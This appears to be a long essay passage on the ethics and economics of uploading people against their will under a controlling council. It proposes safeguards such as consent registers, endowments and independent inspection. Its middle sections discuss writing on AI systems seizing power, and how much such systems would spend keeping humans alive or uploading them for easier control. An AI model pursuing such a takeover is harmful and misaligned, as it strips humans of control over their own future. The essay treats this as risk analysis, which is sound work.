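An uploaded resident would have few of the means that enslaved people used to resist or bargain. She can't run away from a computer unless someone outside helps her, and the council can pause her if she organises a strike. Planters needed people to cut cane, and generals needed soldiers, so even cruel rulers had some reason to bargain. If the council has no use for residents' work, it has less reason to give them anything. Historical cases are therefore likely to make her prospects look better than they are, except those where concern alone was enough to get people better treatment.

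Surveys probably overstate people's concern as well, because respondents don't have to give anything up. In 2012 Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues compared people who imagined choosing between money and sparing a stranger electric shocks with people who actually had to choose. The second group kept more of the money. Someone who rates her moral concern for brain copies at 4 out of 5 might still vote to switch them off if that would halve her electricity bill.

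Laboratory games involve real money, but usually no more than a few hours' pay. A 2019 meta-analysis by Andrea Larney and colleagues found that players in dictator games gave away a slightly smaller share as the stakes rose. None of the experiments had stakes close to what the council would save by keeping 10,000 people cheaply for decades. The games are also anonymous and short, whereas council members might spend years with residents and be ashamed to face them.

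Getting to know outsiders tends to make people like them more. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies in 2006 and found that people with more contact with another group were less prejudiced against it, with an average correlation of −0.21. The effect is modest, and it may arise partly because less prejudiced people seek out contact. Uploaded people would have an advantage over most outsiders in history because they would start with friends and relatives who remember them. A council member whose brother is among the residents may find it hard to think of him as software. But the council decides who can visit, and the members with the most doubts about the upload may never contact the residents.

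## How limited concern shapes treatment over time

Suppose the council's members care about the residents, but only a little. How they treat the residents will then depend on what the residents cost. Say a resident costs $12,000 a year in her body and $2,000 as an emulation, so the council saves $10,000 a year on each person it uploads. If the council has $1 billion a year to spend, keeping all 10,000 residents in their bodies would take 12 per cent of the budget, and running them as emulations would take 2 per cent.

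A council willing to give outsiders 15 per cent of its resources could leave them alone. A council willing to give only 5 per cent could not feed them all, but it could run them all as uploads, so it might scan them out of kindness.

### What it costs to keep people alive

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* applies similar reasoning to a controller with far more resources. Greenblatt imagines AI systems that have seized power and want to spread their industry across the universe. The expansion would kill everyone as a side effect, perhaps by boiling the oceans, unless the systems paused to protect people. Pausing would put some distant galaxies out of reach. Greenblatt guesses that the delay needed to keep people physically alive would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

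He estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of everything the systems would eventually control. Keeping people alive in shelters on a ruined Earth would take less than that, and keeping them only as emulations might take about a trillionth.

If these guesses are roughly right, a controller willing to spend one ten-billionth of its resources on people would have 100 times what it needed to emulate them. But if saving the Earth took close to a billionth, nearly ten times what the controller was willing to spend, it would upload everyone rather than save the planet. Involuntary uploading is therefore most likely under a controller whose concern for people is weak, because one with no concern would have no reason to upload them and one with plenty could leave them where they were. Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems would care enough about people to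 spend more than a ten-billionth on keeping them alive at about 35 per cent.

The difference in the resources each option takes may be smaller than it looks. "Less than a billionth" is an upper limit, so sparing the Earth could take little enough for the controller to accept. In the discussion below the post, Greenblatt also argued that keeping people in their bodies would not take much more than emulating them. The controller would have to round people up whether it meant to shelter them or scan them, and the two delays seem comparable. Once people were safe, the controller would lose almost nothing by giving them a whole star, compared with what it lost to the delay.

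Some commenters thought Greenblatt was underestimating how wasteful bodies are. One assumed that a person living in minimal comfort needs about 100 times their own weight in matter, or 8,000 kilograms. At a computing density the commenter considered a plausible lower bound on what is achievable, that much matter could perform about 10³⁹ operations a second. All the computers in the world today would need about three billion years to perform that many. Another commenter pointed out that the option using the fewest resources is to store the scans and never run them, which Greenblatt counts as killing people.

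A controller might also prefer emulations because they are easier to control. Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who built one superintelligent AI could build another, and that getting rid of them would be easier for the first AI than watching them forever. Uploading them would also remove the danger, since emulations can build only what the controller lets them build. A commenter replied that such a controller could easily run several AI police officers for every human. If so, it could be safe without uploading anyone.

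### Two kinds of slight concern

Soares was writing about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. In a comment, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that this is the wrong case to worry about. He estimated that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a tiny preference for or against people would outweigh the gain. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

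Christiano still thought there was about an even chance that an AI takeover would kill billions, mainly because AI systems might fight one another or humanity, or have other plans for the Earth. In a race between rival controllers, one that delayed by a few days could lose most of what it hoped to win, even if the universe as a whole lost almost nothing.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post questioned whether slight concern leads to any spending. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will buy only peaches, unless they want variety, rather than spend 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples.

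The disagreement is about the shape of the controller's preferences. Let *R* be its resources and *y* the amount it spends on outsiders. One sort of controller spends a fixed share *s* of its resources on outsiders, however rich it becomes. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern, for example if the controller maximised

(1 − *s*) ln(*R* − *y*) + *s* ln *y*.

The best choice is then *y* = *sR*, so if *s* is a ten-billionth, the outsiders get a ten-billionth. Another sort of controller adds everything up in a straight line and maximises

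(*R* − *y*) + *ay*,

where *a* is the value to it of a unit spent on outsiders, compared with a unit spent on itself. If *a* is less than 1, the best choice is *y* = 0. A controller that values outsiders 99 per cent as much as its favourite project still gives them nothing.

Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant any motive strong enough to make a controller give up about a billionth of its resources, even after it discovered how much it could achieve with them. He said this did not assume diminishing returns. One such motive could be respect for the wishes of beings who already exist, which he finds natural because people have it. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics answered that people behave this way because they are bad at grasping large numbers, and that a much more intelligent mind would not have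 this problem. Another commenter added that a controller might care equally little about a vast number of other things, which would compete with humanity for its attention.

Nobody can settle this by examining the preferences of a mind that does not exist, but people and institutions already show both patterns. Someone who gives a tenth of her income to charity gives more when she gets a raise, while an investment fund doesn't put money into its second-best option out of fairness. The council could behave either way with the same members, depending on how it budgets. If it sets aside 2 per cent of its budget for residents every January, the amount they receive grows with its wealth. If the residents have to compete with other projects for every dollar, they may lose each time by a small margin.

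What little concern a controller has may also be for something other than the residents themselves. Soares observed that people who decided to preserve the natural environment might also change it a great deal, such as by ending the suffering of wild animals. Similarly, an AI that cared a little about something like humans might keep an improved imitation of them, which he would not count as survival. A controller could sincerely want there to be cheerful uploaded people and see no loss in replacing gloomy residents with them.

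### The 99.99 per cent split

Shulman and Bostrom describe a bargain in which even a very small share of resources would be generous. They expect that some digital minds, which they call *super-beneficiaries*, could get far more well-being from the same resources than humans can. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent.

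Suppose super-beneficiaries got 99.99 per cent of all resources and ordinary humans got the other 0.01 per cent. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being should find this split about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because an economy of digital minds would be so rich that 0.01 per cent of it would be worth far more than all the world's wealth today. Both sides would therefore do well to agree to the split before they know which of them will be able to impose its first choice.

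On Greenblatt's figures, 0.01 per cent of the resources in the accessible universe is at least 100,000 times the amount needed to preserve the Earth. In their later list of propositions, Bostrom and Shulman also suggest a minimum for each person of one quadrillionth of those resources. For eight billion people, that is eight millionths of the total, or at least 8,000 times the amount needed to preserve the Earth.

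The split depends on astronomical wealth. If the council gave the residents 0.01 per cent of its $1 billion, they would share $100,000 a year, or $10 each. The split also does not specify what form people must be in when they receive their share, so a controller could upload everybody first and then pay in full.

Shulman and Bostrom think such an arrangement is easier to describe than to keep stable. Once one side has all the power, it no longer gains anything from the bargain and could take the last 0.01 per cent too. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement, though someone would have to choose what those minds want.

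### Rulers who need nobody

Most rulers need some people's support, which gives them another reason to treat people decently. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) sets out selectorate theory, which explains how a ruler's policies depend on how many supporters the ruler needs. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues) defines the *selectorate* (*S*) as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* (*W*) as the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The larger the winning coalition, the more a leader emphasises effective public policy.

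The reason is that bribes get more expensive as supporters become more numerous. Suppose the council's leader has $1 million to spend. She can divide it among her supporters, who get $1,000,000/*W* each, or build a water plant worth $1,000 to every person in the region. Her supporters will prefer the plant only if

1,000 > 1,000,000/*W*, or *W* > 1,000.

She needs the votes of 51 of the 100 members, so she can pay each supporter about $19,600. They will take the money, even though the plant would be worth $10.1 million in total to the 10,100 people who live there.

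The ratio *W*/*S* also matters, because a supporter who helps a challenger to power can't be sure of a place in the new coalition. If the challenger chose its members at random, the supporter's chance of a place would be *W*/*S*, or 51 per cent for the council. Now suppose the council gives every resident a vote but arranges the rules so that any 51 people can still keep the leader in office. The supporter's chance falls to 51/10,100, or about 0.5 per cent. He then has much more to lose by defecting, so the leader can pay him less and keep more for herself. The residents still wouldn't get a water plant, even though they could vote.

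In any real state, *W* is above zero, because even the harshest dictator needs soldiers and jailers. A controller whose machines did all the guarding, repairing and tax collecting might need no one. Under the model, it would then have no reason to provide public goods or even to pay bribes, so the residents would get only what it chose to give them. Bostrom and Shulman warn that technology for coordinating large organisations could make despots harder to overthrow and reduce their need to accommodate even the elite.

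Rulers also treat people differently when they don't depend on those people's work. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied how leaders respond to the threat of revolution. A leader can offer more public goods or suppress the ones that help rebels organise, such as freedom of assembly. Governments whose income required little labour from citizens, such as oil money or foreign aid, were more likely to suppress these goods. The council would be in a similar position if its income came from automated factories.

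Soares uses horses as an example. Americans kept about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced them. The horses that remain are kept mostly because people like them, and they are often well treated.

The statistical evidence for selectorate theory is disputed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the technique behind its main tests biased the results by leaving out relevant variables. The theory's originators accepted this criticism but maintained that the size of the winning coalition still predicts what leaders provide. *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons* argues that the effect is conditional, because many public goods also require a state that can plan and deliver them. The council would be highly capable, so a lack of capacity would not stop it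 from helping the residents if it wanted to. None of the data comes from a ruler who needed nobody, so the prediction for that case rests on the logic of the model.

Time in office also seems to matter. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) found that the longer leaders stay in power, the fewer public goods and freedoms they provide, and the larger the share of rewards they hand out as private favours. The effect was smaller than that of coalition size, but an uploaded leader might stay in office for centuries, far longer than a human lifespan allows.

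### Whether luxury would satisfy them

In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley argues that rulers of a virtual world would be hard to satisfy, even though virtual palaces and servants cost almost nothing. Dictators also want security, admiration and the power to make other people live as the dictators think right. They may want real houses for relatives who still have bodies. They rarely retire, however rich they are, because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely. Dearnaley has wondered whether the world should offer retiring dictators a comfortable version of witness protection.

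Luxury that is easy to provide could still help the residents a little by reducing the temptation to steal from them. But it wouldn't protect them from a ruler who wants obedience, because that ruler would still need people to obey. Dearnaley also expects thought police, torture and mind control to be more effective in a virtual world than in a physical one.

His argument that advanced societies can't sustain an oppressed class is more hopeful. But the commenter who replied that a controller could switch troublemakers off also mentioned the quieter method of copying them less often than everyone else.

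### Copying the compliant

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 uploaded residents are unusually obedient. Each year the council needs more workers, so it doubles the number of obedient residents by copying them and copies nobody else. After ten years there are 100 × 2¹⁰, or 102,400, obedient residents and 9,900 others. Obedient residents have gone from 1 per cent of the population to 91 per cent, although the council has not deleted, edited or threatened anyone.

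The council could select for obedience without meaning to. It might copy whoever finished the most work last year, and people who argue with their supervisors tend to finish less. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant person could copy themselves into an enormous exploited underclass if employers wanted such workers. Their doubts about informed consent apply here too, because each copy might truthfully say that it was happy to work for almost nothing. The copies' willingness to do so would lower the pay of people who wanted more.

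Refusing to work would then achieve very little, because the council could replace a striker with another copy of someone who never strikes. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to go further, giving hardware owners a reason to erase an older mind once a newer one can earn more on the same hardware. The replacement can start work at once, whereas a human baby takes nine months to arrive and years to grow up. If software companies treated digital minds as they treat other programs, huge numbers of them could live only briefly.

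Editing is quicker than selection and easier to justify. A commenter on Dearnaley's essay suggests that if humanity could not work out how to make AI safe, it might edit, monitor and control an uploaded human instead. The commenter calls this "pretty dystopian" but would accept it if humanity's survival depended on it. A controller could likewise recognise the cruelty and have a serious reason for it.

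The controller would not be the only source of pressure. Bostrom and Shulman mention that employers, religious authorities, political movements, friends and family might also urge an uploaded person to adjust her own motives. They worry especially about factions that compete to show extreme loyalty. A woman who edits herself to be perfectly loyal to her employer may no longer want to undo the change, because wanting to undo it would be disloyal.

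### A forecast and a story

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed forecast of a society of emulations, which he calls *ems*. He assumes that people can make ems, then applies standard economics and social science to predict what would follow. In his forecast, ems are easy to copy, so competition pushes their wages down to roughly what it costs to run them. A typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed, and many are "spurs", short-lived copies made for a single task. The economy might double every month, so the era could end within a year or two of calendar time, though it would last millennia for the ems. Biological humans are retired and live on their investments.

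In Hanson's scenario, ems are poor even without a tyrant, because there is always another copy willing to do the job. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that ems would be copies of the most docile, robot-like people, and he called the prediction that the economy would double every month the book's craziest claim. Hanson disputed both criticisms. If Caplan is right about docility, the market would select for compliance as the council did, but nobody would be directing it.

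"Lena" (2021), a short story by qntm, is written as an encyclopedia entry about the first runnable scan of a human brain. Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, let researchers make the scan in 2031, but other people later share it and run it without his permission. It becomes popular because it wakes up cheerful and ready to help, having been made before anyone knew what happened to scans. Most later scans wake up terrified. The entry discusses, in the flat tone of a software manual, how to get useful work out of the copies. Together, the copies have lived more than 152 billion subjective years.

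The story is not evidence that any of this will happen, and Hanson's forecast could fail if governments restricted copying or if emulations turned out to be expensive. The two also give different reasons for compliance. Hanson's ems know what kind of world they live in and compete for work in it. The copies of Acevedo cooperate because they don't know, and their owners can keep them ignorant by starting each new copy from the same morning in 2031. A council that could not find enough obedient residents could use that method on almost anyone, provided it had a copy made when the person was in a good mood.

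### Complaints at 1,000 times normal speed

Neglect may be more common than deliberate exploitation. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are almost never good at carrying out very small priorities that take few resources and have little to do with their main work. A council that devoted 0.01 per cent of its attention to the residents might approve a decent welfare policy and then forget to appoint anyone to run it. Greenblatt thinks AI systems might be better at carrying out such priorities.

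Such neglect could be far worse for an emulation that runs fast. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. If a resident runs at 1,000 times normal speed and the council takes a year to hear her complaint, she waits 1,000 subjective years. Even a one-day delay would last nearly three years for her.

| Time the council takes to respond | Time the resident waits at 1,000 times normal speed |
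|---|---|
| One hour | About six weeks |
| One week | About 19 years |
| 30 days | About 82 years |
| One year | 1,000 years |

Suppose an uploaded woman runs a thousand times faster than the people outside, and a fault fills her room with a loud alarm on Friday evening. If the technician who can turn it off comes back on Monday morning, 60 hours later, she will have listened to it for almost seven years. In an ordinary office, being away for the weekend would not count as negligence. Yearly inspections would be a thousand years apart for her.

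Running her slowly creates the opposite problem. If the council ran her at a thousandth of normal speed and gave her 30 days to appeal against a decision, she would have about 43 minutes of experienced time to read the papers, find a lawyer and reply. The council could truthfully say that it had given her the same 30 days as everyone else.

Running the council at her speed would shorten the delays but also speed up politics. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept happening at their historical rate, but on digital timescales, nobody could expect to live through them all. If a society has one serious upheaval every 100 subjective years and runs at 1,000 times normal speed, it will have ten every calendar year. Someone with a biological body would have to survive 800 of them to reach 80.

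### New controllers

Uploaded people who live for a very long time will probably outlast the people who promised to look after them. The council could go bankrupt and sell its computers, lose an election among its own members or fall to a coup. Suppose a cruel controller has a 0.5 per cent chance of taking over each year. The chance that this happens at least once in 40 years is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 per cent. Over 100 years it is about 39 per cent, and over 500 years about 92 per cent.

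If the yearly risk stays the same, arithmetic like this implies that an uploaded person will almost certainly fall under a cruel controller eventually. But the risk might fall. In many countries, the risk that a stranger will capture and enslave you is far lower than in the ancient world, and societies of uploaded people might become safer too. If the yearly risk halved every century, the chance of ever falling under a cruel controller would level off at about 63 per cent. By the same reasoning, residents under a cruel controller become more likely to be rescued over time, but the controller would try to prevent a rescue and could make the wait for one subjectively very long.

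Uploaded people may also be unusually tempting to conquer. Bostrom and Shulman note that an invader who massacres a human population destroys much of what the country can produce. But an attacker who hacks or replaces a digital population can leave the hardware intact and use it immediately. Uploaded people could therefore be in more danger under a kind controller with weak computer security than under an indifferent one with good security.

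Kind treatment can also end even if the same group stays in control. If the council reviews the residents' budget every year and has a 99 per cent chance of renewing it each time, the chance that it renews the budget 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued similarly that an AI system that would choose to save the Earth if asked once might still fail to do so over a long plan, because every step gives it another opportunity to choose something it prefers.

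### Lock-in

A controller could protect the residents from all this by making its rules permanent. *Lock-in* means that those living under a group's values or rule can no longer change them. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI as capable as humans would make extreme lock-in technically possible. Institutions run by such AI could preserve detailed values and pursue them competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

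Tyrannies have usually ended because the tyrant died, his heirs wanted something different, his guards changed sides, his subjects rebelled or foreigners invaded. Digital minds would remove several of these causes. They do not age, and a controller could store their values in many copies and compare the copies to correct errors. If a digital guard began to sympathise with the prisoners, the controller could restart it from an earlier saved state. Rebellion would be very difficult for subjects living on the controller's computers. Foreigners could still invade unless the controller had no serious rivals.

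Finnveden and his colleagues argued about what is feasible, not how likely anyone is to do it. A controller might hesitate to bind itself forever, or its members might disagree about which values to preserve. But a group that expected its successors to be less wise would have a motive to try, and most groups probably expect this of at least some possible successors.

Permanent rules would protect uploaded people from the whims of each new controller, but would also make the first controller's mistakes permanent. Bostrom and Shulman say that exact copies of minds committed to enforcement could uphold tyranny as well as minority rights or the renunciation of war. They advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them.

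The timing matters because a controller would preserve its concern for others at whatever level it had reached. In the surveys of American attitudes to sentient AI, far more people wanted to forbid cruelty than to support welfare standards. If the council made that attitude permanent, it might ban torture but fix the residents' electricity allowance at the minimum that keeps them running. Its members might regret this after 30 years of knowing the residents, but the enforcers would treat their change of heart as an error and correct it.

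## Protecting those who refuse and those already uploaded

Rules that nobody can change could trap the residents, but if the council can change them at any meeting, they may not protect the residents for long. The residents need specific protections, starting before any scan, and somebody has to enforce each one. The council is in the best position to enforce them, but it also has the most to gain from leaving them unenforced.

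### Before the scan

A resident who has refused may one day need to prove it. A register outside the council's control could record everyone's answer, and the law could forbid technicians to scan anyone without their current consent. These measures would protect the 6,000 who refused and the 3,000 whom nobody asked. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which discusses how to prepare for very fast progress in AI, raises the possibility of banning attempts to simulate any living person without their consent. Such a ban would also cover non-destructive scans.

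Services that make digital memorials and AI likenesses already show how consent checks go wrong. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026) examined 93 of them. Fifty-three relied on the word of whoever supplied the material, and another 12 left it unclear how they verified the person represented. Customers had clear steps to follow, such as adding photographs and choosing a voice, but a sibling or former partner who objected could at best use a general contact channel. The council's register would fail in the same way if people could consent with one click but needed a hearing to refuse. Outsiders could test this by posing as residents and timing both processes.

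A resident should be able to withdraw her consent until the technicians put her to sleep. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026), which deals with AI systems that model how a particular person thinks, recommends letting people revoke their consent, including by deactivating the model. Deactivation does no harm if the model feels nothing, but an emulation might be a person. Suppose a woman has a non-destructive scan, regrets it and asks the company to delete the emulation, which is already running and wants to live. She should be able to withdraw and have the stored scan destroyed only until the emulation first wakes.

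England's rules on organ donation offer a model for detecting pressure. Before a living person donates an organ, an independent assessor interviews the donor and the recipient, both separately and together, and looks for signs of coercion or payment. Some transplant teams elsewhere also protect a reluctant donor by telling the family only that she is unsuitable. Assessors could interview applicants for uploading and protect reluctant ones in the same way, provided that the council neither chose the assessors nor paid them for each person they approved. They would probably catch a husband who answered for his wife. They might miss pressure from high food prices, since each applicant could truthfully say that nobody had threatened her. That kind of pressure would show in the total number of applications, for example if it rose from 20 a month to 200 after the clinic closed.

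Refusers also need land and an income that the council can't take away, or hardship will push them to upload. They need enough neighbours, too, to share the cost of local services. A hospital that costs $6 million a year costs $1,000 per person if 6,000 people use it and $10,000 if only 600 do, so the refusers could lose it even if everyone else uploaded voluntarily. An independent trust should therefore guarantee a hospital, a school and a water supply as well as cash. At a 2 per cent return after inflation, paying $12,000 a year for each of 6,000 people takes an endowment of $3.6 billion, more than three years of the council's whole budget. A trust with less would depend on yearly payments from the council, and refusers might first notice a shortfall when they had to travel further to see a doctor.

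### Keeping an uploaded person running

After the scan, the council could delete a resident or leave her switched off. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) work out how American law might prevent this for future AI systems that qualify as persons. They propose a right to continued existence, which would forbid permanent deletion, but leave open whether it would include access to energy.

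They argue that a pause does not breach this right if it preserves the system's state, and that it restricts only liberty, as quarantine does. They compare a paused system to someone in dreamless sleep and say that it loses no future opportunities. The last claim is hard to accept for an uploaded resident with a family. If the council paused her for 20 years and restarted her intact, she would have missed her daughter's childhood.

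Alexander and Simon agree that a pause without end amounts to deletion. They would have a board review each pause at fixed intervals, and they think the government might have to justify continuing it. Each system could name an agent in advance to speak for it while it was unconscious. An uploaded resident would also need an agent, because she couldn't object to a pause while it lasted.

Someone must also pay for the electricity, because older minds may not earn enough to cover it, as Shulman and Bostrom warn. Paying $2,000 a year at the same 2 per cent return requires an endowment of $100,000. The council would recover that amount from ten years of savings on her body. Trustees in another country could hold the money.

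The guarantee should specify running speed as well as money. Sandberg, quoted by Gizmodo, asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can interact with non-digital society. Without this right, the council could keep its promise to run a resident while giving her only one day of experience every 1,000 days. If the council also controlled her clocks, she might not notice the slowdown, though a sister who telephoned her would notice it.

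Outside contact is therefore itself a protection. In *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, the fictional uploaded man LoadBear lets strangers run copies of him if they give each copy uncensored access to at least one outside body, such as the government of Canada. A copy whose owner cuts it off will consider itself free and look for another server. According to the FAQ, an owner could ignore these terms, but the copy would then have no reason to work. That gives an employer a good reason to comply, but a council that doesn't need the residents' labour could still ignore the terms.

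### Copies, edits and a way back to a body

A resident also needs to be able to accept or refuse each copy, each edit and each return to an earlier saved state separately. LoadBear regards a rollback as much the same as killing the running copy. He refuses to be bound by anything he agreed to while drunk. The council could use edits to make a resident compliant far more precisely than alcohol could, so someone outside the council should hold the earlier copies that can veto edits.

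Machines that block anyone from copying or altering her without her key would help enforce this, but the council might secretly build machines without that restriction. Secret copies would still use electricity, so if the data centre drew enough power for 14,000 people when the register listed 10,000, auditors should find out why, though the residents might just be running fast.

A right to return to a body would lessen the wrong of confinement. The council could keep tissue from which someone might one day grow a new body, and lend out robot bodies until then. But if it promises a biological body only "where possible", the council will decide what is possible, and it saves $10,000 a year on each person it decides can't have one. Alexander and Simon suggest that governments might have to spend a set amount each year on finding ways to release the systems they have paused. The council should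 likewise have to fund research into new bodies, and outsiders should be suspicious if the waiting list grows while no research is being done.

### The right to stop

Even the cruelest ruler's victims eventually die, but an uploaded person might not. She therefore needs a right to end her own emulation, as a last protection against endless captivity. The right must cover her backups, or the controlling group could undo her decision by restarting a version saved last month. It can't cover other running copies of her, who should decide for themselves.

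If an uploaded resident has the option of dying, other people may want her to use it. The philosopher J. David Velleman argued in 1992 that giving someone this option can harm them, because they can no longer go on living by default and may have to justify staying alive. In Oregon, where some terminally ill people can get drugs to end their lives, more than 40 per cent of those who died this way in 2023 had been concerned about being a burden. An uploaded resident who reads every January what her electricity costs could easily have the same concern.

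Employers might press uploaded workers to accept deletion. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a business that saves a worker's state when she is freshest, starts a copy from it for each short task and deletes the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold, so workers who accepted deletion would outcompete those who did not. Some would accept it sincerely, since a person who thinks psychological similarity is what matters may see losing an hour-old copy as no worse than forgetting an evening out. But people who do mind would then have to agree to their own deletion to find work. Courts should refuse to enforce any contract that requires an upload to stop running, even though this would take away a choice that a few people want.

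The risk of suicide during temporary despair also grows with the length of a life. Suppose a resident has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a despair so deep that she would end her life at once if she could, but would recover if she couldn't. The chance that this happens at least once is about 8 per cent over 80 years and about 63 per cent over 1,000 years (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Letting her pause herself could resolve much of this conflict. She should be able to do so immediately and choose a date to be woken, and her agent should make sure that somebody wakes her. To end her life permanently, she should have to ask repeatedly over several months of her own time and speak privately with an assessor, who can first offer her less work, a robot body or a move to other hardware. If she is suffering, she can be paused between interviews so that the wait doesn't prolong it. Nobody who might inherit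 her running costs should have any part in the decision, and the council should not get her endowment back.

The procedure could fail by being too permissive or too strict. If low earners ended their lives at five times the rate of high earners, the right to die would have become a way to remove poorer residents. If assessors had turned down every request for 50 years, residents would have no such right in practice.

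### Inspecting private computers

These protections all depend on somebody noticing a breach. Bostrom and Shulman point out that people could imprison, mistreat or kill a digital mind without anyone outside the computer knowing. They conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can hold such minds, including privately owned machines, perhaps through something like child protection services.

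Inspecting a computer that runs an uploaded person could mean reading that person's mind. Occasional visits would be less intrusive, but they would find prisoners too slowly. If inspectors checked a random 1 per cent of machines each month, they would take just over eight years on average to reach a particular prisoner. If her mind ran at 1,000 times normal speed, she would experience that wait as more than 8,000 years.

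Bostrom and Shulman suggest having a digital mind with full access inspect the machine, report whether a crime is taking place and then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked. Shulman had earlier proposed a version for treaties between states. Each side would contribute copies to a joint team enclosed in a tamper-resistant open-source program. The members would regularly return to a saved state and could send only short, public messages, to stop them from smuggling out secrets in code.

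Short messages can still reveal a lot if the council chooses the questions. Fourteen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one person among 10,000, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. The council could find the author of an anonymous petition in an afternoon. The law should therefore set a short, public list of questions, all of them about abuse. If criticising the council were a crime, the council could use the inspector to police people's thoughts, even if the inspector forgot what it had seen afterwards.

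Forgetting also has drawbacks. An inspector that remembers nothing of last year's visit can't see that a resident has slowly become more docile. Nobody can cross-examine it about what it saw, so anyone it accuses would need a second inspection by an inspector from a different builder. The inspector may also be a person. If so, on the branching view of identity, discarding its memories after each inspection could end a life, and a system that inspected 10,000 machines a day could end 10,000 lives a day. Engineers should use unconscious software if it can do the job.

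Inspectors can do much of their work without reading anyone's thoughts. They could begin by checking the power supply and the records of copying, editing and speed, and then talk to the occupant without the owner listening. They should look inside her mind only with her permission or, if she can't answer, with a court order. Encryption that keeps the council out of her thoughts could also hide a private torture chamber, so she should be able to let inspectors in, and the owner should not be able to keep them out. This wouldn't help someone whose captor had edited her to send inspectors away, so the editing records need to be stored elsewhere.

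In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) doubts that inspection would achieve much. He cites studies in which compulsory reporting and investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing. Digital inspectors could look everywhere, unlike social workers, but they would still need someone to act on their reports.

### Enforcers, armies and a minimum share

Bostrom and Shulman suggest giving part of that job to *treaty bots*, AI agents built to enforce an agreement. For many purposes these would need at least human-level ability. Two parties who distrust each other could build one together and make it transparent to both, but this fails if one side can't spot a flaw the other has hidden. Alternatively, the less expert side could design the bot and the more expert side could inspect it, but this fails if the less expert side can't build a good enough one.

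The residents would have less expertise than the council, so they would need engineers whom the council doesn't pay. They would also need the council to sign an agreement. Bostrom and Shulman think AI would be more useful for enforcing agreements than for reaching them, and a council that already controls everything has little reason to reach one.

They also say that several groups should jointly supervise and control any AI police or army, to prevent a coup. Suppose the council, the residents and a neighbouring state each hold a key to the region's robot guards. If any two keys can send the guards into a resident's home, the council needs to win over only one other holder. It would be safer to require all three keys for an attack and let any one holder call it off. But then the council could also call off a rescue, so the neighbour would need forces of its own.

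Bostrom and Shulman list several possible minimums for the division of wealth, each of which they find plausible, but less so than the one before. The first is that everyone should have access to at least a fantastically good life. The most demanding is that existing humanity should control perhaps 10 per cent of all accessible resources, spread broadly. Ten per cent of the council's budget would be $100 million a year, or $10,000 for each resident. That would pay for a comfortable emulation but not for a body, which costs $12,000, so a share that sounds generous could still force people to upload. Residents who refuse need a minimum tied to the cost of staying as they are. They should also own the assets that produce it, since an annual payment is easier to stop.

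Permanent enforcement can protect a tyrant's decrees as well as minority rights, so the more effective these enforcers are, the more it matters what they enforce. In Shulman's scenario, a government could staff its army and police with copies of one reliable mind, perhaps one for every other resident. Cold Takes adds that whoever sets up a virtual community might build in software that resets the community and the people in it.

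An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad treaty, but when a good one lapsed, the residents would lose their protection from the council. It seems safer to make only a few protections permanent, such as the right to leave and the ban on torture, because these also help people escape other problems. The council should be able to amend the others, but need the residents' agreement to weaken them.

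### Goodwill and power

Chomanski uses a thought experiment to test how much protection goodwill provides. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child for a man called Balthasar, but the child's body will contain a device that lets him change the child's personality or kill the child at any time. Accepting is permissible if everybody in Balthasar's world always acts justly, but not if everybody is cruel. In the real world, it depends on whether institutions give him a reason to behave well, and the people who run those institutions are no better than he is.

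Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish, she can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. His kindness changes none of these conditions, but other protections can give her another source for what she needs or limit his freedom to withhold it.

Votes and vetoes limit the council's freedom to withhold support from uploaded residents. With equal votes, the residents would make up 99 per cent of the electorate, though the council could pause them on election day. A veto over new laws won't keep anyone running if funding ends whenever the council doesn't renew it, so payments should continue unless the residents agree to end them. Chomanski doubts that ordinary voters would learn enough about emulations to protect them. That is a fair worry about voters with bodies,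 but uploaded residents would have good reason to learn.

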